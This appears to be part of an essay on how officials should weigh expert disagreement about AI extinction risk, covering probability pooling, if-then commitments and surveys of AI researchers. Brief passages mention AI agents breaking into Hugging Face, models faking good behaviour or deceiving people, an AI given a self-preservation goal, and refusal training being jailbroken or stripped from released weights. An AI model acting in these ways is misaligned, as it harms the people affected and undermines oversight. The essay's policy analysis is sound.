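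Trump's reasoning also conflicts with Ng's. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Ng argues that they call for regulation because it would hurt their competitors more. If Trump is right that regulation would ruin the big companies, they can hardly be asking for it to protect their market.

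Trump's allies gave other reasons. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, pointed to failed predictions, saying that people had seen this movie before, with everybody expecting to be dead in ten years. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, questioned the motives behind the warnings and blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, came closest to LeCun's view when he said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

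The argument from rivalry with China depends on what China does. Trump wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but did not say where Xi had announced this. That weekend, however, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, according to Anews' *I am the hoax buster* (2026). His warning was about hostile states and gives little sign that Beijing would accept limits on its own laboratories.

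### Lack of proof and proof of safety

Nobody has proved that AI will or won't kill everyone. Ng's estimate of one in 10 million is open to the objection that Narayanan and Kapoor make to Hinton's, since it too lacks past cases or an established theory to support it. Such a low estimate also takes remarkable confidence. Suppose extinction requires engineers to lose control of a very capable system and that system then to kill everyone. Someone who gave each step a chance of only one in a thousand would arrive at one in a million, ten times Ng's figure.

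Sceptics can reply that a state which demanded proof of safety would have to forbid almost every new technology. This is a good argument against a ban until the risk is zero, but it does not justify treating the risk as zero. Doubts about the companies' motives do not justify that either. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that the warnings are self-serving but hold that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Only an argument about the machines themselves, such as LeCun's, can show that the risk is small.

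### How the sceptics' forecasts have fared

LeCun's argument depends partly on his judgement of what AI can learn, and some of his earlier judgements can be checked. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

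Other doubters also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued that deep learning had hit a wall, though LeCun and Hinton both disagreed, according to VentureBeat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament that year, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters also rated extinction by 2100 much less likely than the AI experts did.

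Scientists who warn of extinction have also made bad forecasts. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. Errors about the speed of AI progress are weak direct evidence about its danger, though they do undercut the assurance that engineers will have plenty of time.

Several of the sceptics' claims still stand. LeCun said in June 2026 that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center" in the next year, and it is too early to check that forecast. He may also be right that language models alone will never match human intelligence, but that claim is becoming hard to test because developers now also train their models on images and by trial and error. His point about the physical world has held up best, and he still expects robots to need a new kind of system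 before they can do things they weren't trained to do.

But he now makes an important exception for mathematics and software. The agents that entered Hugging Face used software skills, and AI researchers use both mathematics and software to build the next generation of models. A system could therefore do serious damage through computers, or speed up AI research, while knowing very little about how physical objects move.

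## The view that disagreement is a reason to take precautions

Officials who have listened to both LeCun and Hinton may still be unable to tell which of them is right. If they then do nothing, they are betting that LeCun is. People who hold the precaution view think this is a bad bet because losing it would be much worse than taking unnecessary precautions. Unnecessary precautions waste money and delay some useful products, but a government that takes none cannot undo the harm if Hinton is right.

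### What Bengio and Hinton argue

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio wrote that "precisely because of our disagreements" about the future of AI, people need plans that cover all the possibilities. Before ChatGPT he had expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, and by 2023 he had cut that to 5 to 20. Having misjudged the speed once, he preferred what he called "agnostic prudence". He also distinguished unlikely events from uncertain ones. If a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unknown, he thinks people should work on the details before dismissing it.

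A year later, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* put the burden of proof on those who see nothing to worry about. He argued that they should bring very strong evidence because so much is at stake, and that many of them had offered him only intuitions. Laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up, so a government that waits for scientists to agree may start too late. He and Hinton also signed the letter supporting SB 1047, which described the timing as uncertain. Fortune (2025) later quoted him as saying that even a 1 per cent chance of an event like extinction is "not acceptable".

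Hinton's public estimate of the risk, 10 to 20 per cent, already takes into account the views of people who disagree with him. He said in 2024 that he really thought the risk was above 50 per cent, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He gives the lower figure because other people he knows think the risk is lower. An official who averaged his public figure with a sceptic's would therefore count the sceptics' views twice.

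### Two ways to average the same experts

Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent and an equally qualified group puts it at 0.1 per cent. A government is considering a precaution that would remove a tenth of the risk, however large the risk is, and would cost 0.2 per cent of what the catastrophe would destroy. If the loss would be $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, the precaution costs $200 billion. With p as the chance of the catastrophe, the precaution saves on average

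0.1 × p × $100 trillion = p × $10 trillion,

which is more than $200 billion whenever p is above 2 per cent.

The government has two values of p and needs one. The simple average is (10 + 0.1) ÷ 2, or about 5 per cent. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9, and a 0.1 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 999, so the geometric mean is odds of about 1 to 95, or a chance of about 1 per cent.

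| Estimate the government uses | Chance | Expected saving | Worth $200 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 10% | $1 trillion | Yes |
| Simple average | 5.05% | $505 billion | Yes |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.04% | $104 billion | No |
| Sceptical group | 0.1% | $10 billion | No |

The choice of averaging rule decides the matter, although neither group has learned anything new about AI.

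*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, defends the simple average. If one of the two groups is right and each is equally likely to be, the true figure has an even chance of being 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, which gives an overall probability of 5.05 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds can also produce probabilities that do not add up to 100 per cent. For example, suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give a different event 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent. The geometric mean gives each event about 32.5 per cent, for a total of about 97 per cent. It also lets one very confident estimate dominate the result. If the sceptical group lowered its estimate to one in a billion, the simple average would stay at about 5 per cent, but the geometric mean would fall to about one in 95,000.

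The simple average has the opposite weakness, as a commenter on the post showed with a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and a tenth, who is confused, puts it at one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in 20 million. Geometric averaging also did slightly better on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a Brier score of 0.116 against 0.122 for the simple average (lower is better). But no question about human extinction can have resolved as yes, so this result gives little guidance on that risk.

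Neither rule takes account of how the experts reached their estimates. If both groups began with the same odds and then saw separate evidence, the right way to combine their estimates is to multiply their current odds and divide by the starting odds. If both began at 1 per cent, the answer is 1.1 per cent, close to the geometric mean. If they began at 10 per cent, only the sceptics learned anything, and the answer is 0.1 per cent. If they began at 0.1 per cent, the answer is 10 per cent. *Support for Geometric Pooling* cites a related proof that, apart from trivial cases, a weighted arithmetic average cannot match this kind of reasoning when experts share a starting point. Nobody knows whether Hinton and LeCun share a starting point, or what it would be.

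Officials would probably do better to ask how likely it is that the worried group is right. If that chance is w, the precaution is worth its cost when w × 10% + (1 − w) × 0.1% is more than 2 per cent, which happens when w is above about 19 per cent. To justify refusing it, officials would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that the sceptics are right, and a layperson who cannot judge which experts are more reliable has no good reason to be that sure. This is the most persuasive form of the precaution view, but it depends on the price. If the same precaution cost $600 billion, it would be worth taking only when w was above about 60 per cent.

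Bengio's 2023 method amounts to a simple average, but it first breaks the risk into steps. He asks experts for four probabilities, all on the assumption that governments bring in no relevant new rules:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will instruct it to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
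- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D), and Bengio would average this product over the experts' answers. An expert who answers 50, 20, 30 and 80 per cent gets a risk of 4.4 per cent. If that expert became 99 per cent confident in the defences and kept the other answers, the risk would fall to 0.2 per cent and the $200 billion precaution would no longer be worth its cost. The formula covers catastrophes short of extinction, and it treats B and C as independent, which they may not be. It is useful because two experts can see which answer they disagree on.

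### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

Yudkowsky and Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, find the split itself alarming. In "But experts don't all agree about the risks!", from *If Anyone Builds It*, they contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists, they say, would almost all have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. Two of the three Turing laureates of deep learning warn of disaster, and the third dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that experts in a mature field don't disagree like this about how a machine works, and conclude that AI is still at the stage of alchemy.

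Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a scientific field's immaturity is usually a good sign. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a bomb, because that requires people who understand it in detail. AI is different because engineers train a model rather than design its inner workings, and it becomes capable without anyone knowing quite how. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger bombs without understanding them, while most of the leading physicists begged the others to stop.

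They concede that the split does not prove their thesis. It may not even be much evidence for it. In Goldman's terms, it is evidence only if scientists would be more likely to disagree if AI were deadly than if it were safe, and in a young field they would probably disagree either way. Young fields also raise false alarms. In 1974, biologists who had recently learned to splice genes asked colleagues to halt some experiments, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with containment rules the next year, and the US government later relaxed the rules when the feared accidents did not happen. Some physicists had wrongly feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. But young fields give false reassurance too. In 1933, twelve years before atomic bombs destroyed two cities, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist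 of his time, called the idea of drawing power from atoms "moonshine".

The field's immaturity therefore weakens confident estimates on both sides. It counts against Ng's one in 10 million, a figure nobody could know in a field this unsettled, and against the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They could reply that people who build a powerful machine without understanding it should expect it to go wrong, as an amateur's first rocket usually does. But that is a claim about how hard AI is to control, and expert disagreement does little to support it. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to judge the arguments directly.

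### Objections to precaution

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with Pascal's wager is a serious objection, because a large enough loss can make any precaution look worthwhile. Bengio replies that the wager needs an infinite loss and a probability that may shrink towards zero, and that AI involves neither. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the probability of extinction-level harm at 5 per cent, and adds that many of the losses leading up to it would be finite. The example above partly supports him. At Ng's estimate of one in 10 million, the precaution would be worth at most $1 million, so officials could reject a rule that cost more. The calculation stops working if officials count everyone who might ever live, because the loss then has no obvious limit.

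Bengio, however, calls a 1 per cent risk unacceptable, which this calculation does not support. At 1 per cent, the $200 billion precaution saves $100 billion on average, so it isn't worth buying. To defend his view, he would have to value human survival at far more than $100 trillion, as many people would, or refuse to weigh it against money at all. He does accept that experts' intuitive estimates, which he compares to economists' long-term predictions, cannot drive policy alone.

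Precautions also do harm. Slower AI research could delay new medicines, and Bengio is willing to accept a cure for cancer "a bit later" in exchange for time to make AI controllable. Patients who would die in the meantime could reasonably ask how sure he is that the delay is needed. Their deaths should be counted in the cost of the precaution, which I arbitrarily set at $200 billion in my example.

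Rules about who may build the strongest systems can also leave a few companies or officials with enormous power. Bengio shares this fear and suggests putting independent scientists and members of the public on the boards of AI companies, and giving trustworthy researchers controlled access to models that are too dangerous to publish. In 2023 he also proposed neutral international bodies that would combine the roles of the nuclear inspectorate IAEA and the physics laboratory CERN. He answers those who expect a surveillance state by arguing that an authoritarian government would make extinction more likely, since nobody could correct its false beliefs. His proposals require governments to behave better than many sceptics expect. If concentrated power restored half of the risk that the precaution removed, the break-even chance would double to 4 per cent, and even the simple average would barely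 exceed it.

The experts are not independent of one another either. Bengio calls LeCun a friend and has debated him many times, so each knows the other's arguments, and scientists on the same side share even more. Extra signatures on a warning may therefore add little evidence. This weakens the case of campaigners who count names more than it weakens the calculation, which requires only about a one-in-five chance that the worried group is right. Careful reasoning by one scientist could justify that estimate, whereas copied opinions could not, even if a hundred scientists held them.

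### Commitments that take effect only if a danger appears

Some policies impose little burden if the sceptics are right. The best known is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explains in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). It takes the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer delays the model if the safeguards are not ready. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

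Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model has this ability, its developer may offer it only in ways that reliably defeat determined attempts to get the advice, and must store it securely enough that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

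People who expect the danger soon would expect safeguards soon, and people who think it will never come would expect to pay for little more than the tests. In the example of the two groups of experts, if testing costs $5 billion and the $200 billion precaution follows only if a model crosses the tripwire, sceptics who put the chance of that at 1 per cent expect to pay 5 + 1% × 200, or $7 billion. That is less than the $10 billion they expect to save, so both groups would accept the policy and officials would not need to choose an averaging rule. This assumes that the tests catch the danger and that the developer stops.

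The ideal test of whether an AI model helps people make weapons would ask novices to make a real one, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run it. Researchers can substitute a harmless microbe, or have a human expert play the part of a future AI and record where the advice helps most. The most common tests in 2024 were simple questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails them is probably no use to a terrorist, but one that passes may only have memorised the answers. Testers can also miss some of what a model can do, so Karnofsky recommends starting safeguards when a model comes near the level of ability that would require them.

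The safeguards are also a problem. In 2024 users could still prompt models into answering requests they were trained to refuse, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could undo its refusal training. So a developer could not openly release a model that had crossed the tripwire without breaking the commitment. Ng's objection to safety rules would then still apply, but only to models that had failed a test.

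In 2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had frameworks of this kind, and Anthropic promised to pause development when it needed to, a promise it dropped in February 2026. A reader of *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a LessWrong post that favours a treaty built on such commitments, had asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should pause now. Someone writing triggers for a pause in 2020 might have listed an AI that appeared to deceive people or to fake good behaviour, and models have since done these things or come close. Sceptics could instead conclude that people who write triggers years ahead choose bad ones.

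The evidence-first camp has come close to the same idea. Transformer pointed out that the blueprint Bommasani and his co-authors requested strikingly resembles an if-then commitment. Supporters of precaution want governments to decide which findings trigger which responses before a dangerous model exists, because once it does, its developer will have billions of dollars at stake in the decision.

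## How divided AI scientists are, according to surveys

Most AI researchers have never debated Hinton or signed an open letter, so the disagreement among the Turing laureates may be a poor guide to what most researchers think. Surveys reach far more people, but their results look contradictory. In one, half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or a comparable outcome at 10 per cent or more, while in another only 3 per cent named such an outcome as their main worry.

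### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has run the best-known series of surveys since 2016. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it invited people who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 15 per cent, or 2,778 researchers, replied. The most quoted question was about the chance that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

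The 1,321 people who answered this question did not all agree that the risk is small, although their median answer was 5 per cent. Their mean was 16.2 per cent. Since nobody in the lower half answered above 5 per cent, the upper half must have averaged at least 2 × 16.2 − 5, or 27.4 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) points out that answers ran from 0 to 100 per cent, so the group included people as worried as Hinton and people as relaxed as Ng.

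Many individual respondents were also uncertain. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, and her colleagues reported that 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

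AI Impacts gave different versions of the extinction question to randomly chosen groups:

| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The group asked about extinction through loss of control gave a median probability twice as high as the group asked about extinction from AI advances in general, probably because the narrower question suggested a particular story. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability cannot be higher than the total. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

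AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It emailed 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 10 per cent replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general question was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

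The median had doubled in a year, while the mean had risen by only two points. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a fairly small share of respondents change their answers. The fall in the response rate may also have changed who was in the sample. Neither explanation rules out a real increase in concern. These answers came 19 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the same people might answer differently now.

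### Surveys that asked something else

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object to how AI Impacts framed its questions, because it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and asks them for a single probability. They also note AI Impacts' focus on existential risk. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5.3 per cent finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

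O'Donovan and his co-authors asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers by topic. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent). Only 3.4 per cent of the answers were about existential risk. They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and worry about how people will use it.

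The question doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because someone who thinks extinction 10 per cent likely may still worry most about fake news, which is already here. AI Impacts respondents show the same pattern. In the 2024 round, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent thought so of powerful AI with badly set goals. The result also depends on how the London team sorted the answers, since it counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) separately from existential risk. Together the three topics could account for as much as 8.4 per cent, nearly the same as misinformation.

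The London survey is more useful on researchers' overall outlook. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks, 33 per cent saw about as many of each, and 9 per cent saw more risks. The survey let respondents decide what artificial general intelligence meant, and 51 per cent thought it inevitable while 24 per cent disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or control (5 per cent against 1 per cent). Some of the disagreement about danger therefore probably comes from disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

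Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports similar results. In 2024 Pew surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States, found through AI conferences, and asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Of these, 47 per cent were more excited, 15 per cent were more concerned, and 38 per cent felt both equally. Pew also asked about specific worries, including job losses, bias and impersonation, but not about extinction. Among experts at universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, against 39 per cent of those at private companies. A survey that draws mostly on academics will therefore underrepresent the more confident views of experts in industry.

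The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now questions a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and checks their forecasts against events. In the spring of 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* article on the panel concluded that AI would probably not kill everyone but that the odds were worryingly high. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts also gave a chance of roughly 25 per cent that two more of eight large democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI advanced rapidly. Panel members differ widely even about technical milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports their 2025 forecasts of whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems,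 which are famous mathematical puzzles, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at about 30 per cent or less.

Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. More than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10 per cent or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That share is no higher than the AI Impacts result from 2024. But the question was different, and with 103 respondents the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random.

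### Who answers, and what they think the words mean

A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected to its 15 per cent response rate because researchers who do not worry about AI may not bother with a survey about it. AI Impacts had tried to reduce this problem by revealing little about the survey's content in its invitations. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have made its method look weaker than it is.

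If researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply in 2024 as the others, the 51 per cent among respondents would mean 34 per cent among everyone AI Impacts invited. If they were half as likely to reply, it would mean 68 per cent. In both cases at least a third would share the concern, but the survey can't establish whether they are a majority.

Self-selection can be far stronger than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50 per cent to nearly the same question from a Harvard audience before a talk on the subject. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts survey, because their employers publish less than they once did. The nonprofit Palisade Research has interviewed twelve current and former employees of these companies on video. According to SMARTmania's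 *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

The surveys also define experts differently. An author at a leading AI conference may have spent years making image recognition faster without studying how an AI system might escape control. The London team's sample included social scientists who study AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 people with experience of identifying or managing AI's harms, including staff of safety organisations and policy institutes. They know more about the danger, but many presumably chose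 the work because they already feared it. People who chose to build AI may lean the other way. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, found that across 71 imagined developments, 119 academic AI experts saw less risk and more benefit than 1,110 members of the public.

NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that the 272 specialists put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent by 2030. That is higher than the AI Impacts median and for a much nearer date, but catastrophic harm here meant mass casualties or losses of more than $100 billion, which a severe cyberattack could cause without threatening humanity's survival.

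The AI Impacts survey question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, but campaigners and journalists often mention only extinction. In November 2026 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Nobody knows how much of that 10 per cent is for extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had already criticised AI Impacts' framing and the headlines that followed.

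### Numbers that depend on the form of the question

People who have never estimated a probability take hints from how the question is worded. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute has described an experiment in which members of the public gave a median of about 5 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100. When the researchers asked for odds instead and gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, the median fell to about one in 30 million. The examples may have pushed people towards tiny numbers, just as a blank percentage box pushes them towards 1, 5 or 10. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and might be less affected, but a median of 5 or 10 per cent among them could still partly reflect the percentage format.

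Published survey results can also anchor later answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes how researchers asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. They warn that the models are probably repeating expert polls in their training data. An official who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may therefore get the same survey results again.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) acknowledges that its respondents are not expert forecasters, and the 2024 answers about timing are a good reason to be cautious about the same people's extinction estimates. Researchers estimated an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance that machines could automate every occupation by 2098. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are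 56 years apart.

Pollsters can also misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of its members would choose each of several scenarios in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. On average, experts expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent probability that the scenario would happen, then corrected the wording after a reader objected.

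### What the two-against-one picture gets wrong

Most researchers who answer surveys expect AI to do at least as much good as harm, but most also do not consider the risk of catastrophe negligible. Many people hold both views. Luye Bao and colleagues, whose survey of 2,352 AI scientists O'Donovan and his co-authors summarise, found that the largest group (41 per cent) saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 21 per cent were mainly positive and 10 per cent were sceptical.

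LeCun holds the majority view on scaling. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. His "zero concerns" about extinction look much less typical. Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within thirty years is close to the middle of the answers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, though that survey set no deadline and included disempowerment. Hinton's reputation as an alarmist may therefore come more from his urgency than from his estimate.

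The surveys show a continuous spread of opinion, with many researchers in the middle who are both hopeful and uneasy. Counting the laureates as two against one wrongly suggests two camps, with the larger one alarmed. AI researchers also agree far less about the risk than climate scientists do about the cause of global warming. An official could fairly say that AI researchers disagree widely about the size of the risk, and that a substantial share of them think it is at least one in ten. It would be wrong to say that most of the field expects disaster, or that only a fringe fears it.

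Severin Field's 2025 survey looked at why experts disagree, and none of the larger surveys can explain it by counting answers.

### A survey that could settle the question

A better survey would draw a random sample from a full list of a defined population, including staff of the leading companies, and keep the sample small enough to follow up with each person. With a 10 per cent response, the 51 per cent who put the risk at one in ten or more could in principle represent anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the people invited. With a 70 per cent response, the range would shrink to between 36 and 66 per cent. Officials would therefore learn more from 500 researchers whom interviewers had paid and telephoned than from several thousand who happened to open an email.

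The interviewers would ask separately about extinction, permanent loss of control and the death of a tenth of humanity, each by a stated date. They would randomly vary whether people answered in percentages or odds, and report how much this changed the answers. They could also ask for the steps behind each estimate, as Bengio proposed, and include a few forecasting questions whose answers would be known within a year or two. Officials could then see whether the researchers who forecast most accurately were more or less worried than the rest. The same people would need to answer again after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because with a new sample each time, nobody could tell whether researchers had changed their minds or different researchers had replied.

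## Whether the dispute is scientific or amplified by interested parties

A better survey could measure how many researchers fear extinction, but an official could not use it to judge whether anyone was arguing in bad faith. Both sides allege bad faith. Some people who fear AI think technology companies promote the sceptics to delay regulation, as tobacco and oil companies once did. LeCun and Ng think the leading AI companies promote fear to win rules that keep out competitors.

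### The charge that companies manufacture doubt

The comparison with tobacco and oil comes from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In December 1953, after experiments had shown that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the big American tobacco companies met a public-relations firm in New York. They set up a research committee that paid scientists and publicised reasons to doubt that smoking caused cancer. As long as the public thought scientists were still arguing, legislators had a reason to wait. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." The book also follows a few eminent physicists from one dispute to the next. One of them, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, ran a research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds and later became a prominent doubter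 of global warming.

AI companies have a similar motive, since strict rules could cost them billions, and they can quote eminent sceptics. LeCun worked at Meta for twelve years. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigns against strict AI rules, was a lead investor when Li's World Labs raised $230 million in 2024. In 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that announced more than $100 million to help candidates who favour light regulation. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving.

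People who make this charge need not think LeCun is lying. Some of the scientists paid by tobacco companies sincerely doubted the link between smoking and cancer, and the companies used their money to choose whose doubts the public heard.

### The charge that companies manufacture fear

In October 2023 Ng accused some large companies of "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", as quoted in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of "massive corporate lobbying" for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He thought this would lead to a "catastrophe" in which a few companies controlled AI.

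Big companies can gain from costly rules if the rules hurt smaller competitors more. If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on compliance, a company with revenue of $20 billion would hardly be affected, but a start-up with 15 employees would probably close. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave some support to the charge that big AI companies want regulation for this reason when he asked US senators in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models.

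Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, told TheWrap that people who fear AI might be helping big companies unintentionally. The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans were good for their business. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay. His firm was investing in AI companies at the time, so the charge of regulatory capture also came from an interested party.

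A scientist can worry about both the risks of AI and regulatory capture. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that deep learning alone is enough for general intelligence, called for regulation in 2023 but told readers of Communications of the ACM that he was "really, really worried" about governments writing rules to suit the biggest companies.

LeCun's accusation has softened. While he was at Meta, he said that Amodei, who warned about AI while building it, was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" unless he had a superiority complex, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. In 2026 he called Amodei deluded and crazy but honest, according to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*. If Amodei is honest, he is not manufacturing fear, though he could still lobby for bad laws. LeCun also called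 the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable for the industry, according to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*. That is hard to reconcile with Ng's view that companies use the warnings to attract investors. Warnings that frighten customers might still help a company get the laws it wants, and LeCun still makes that charge.

### Interests on record

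LeCun's views partly suited Meta. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* pointed out that Meta relied on open models such as Llama, which strict rules could have threatened. On 31 October 2023, LeCun posted that at least one Big Tech company was releasing open models and "not lying" about existential risk, according to DailyAI. He evidently meant his employer. It was awkward for Meta, however, that he kept saying language models would not lead to human-level intelligence while the company spent billions on them. He now gains if investors believe him, since AMI Labs is building an alternative to language models.

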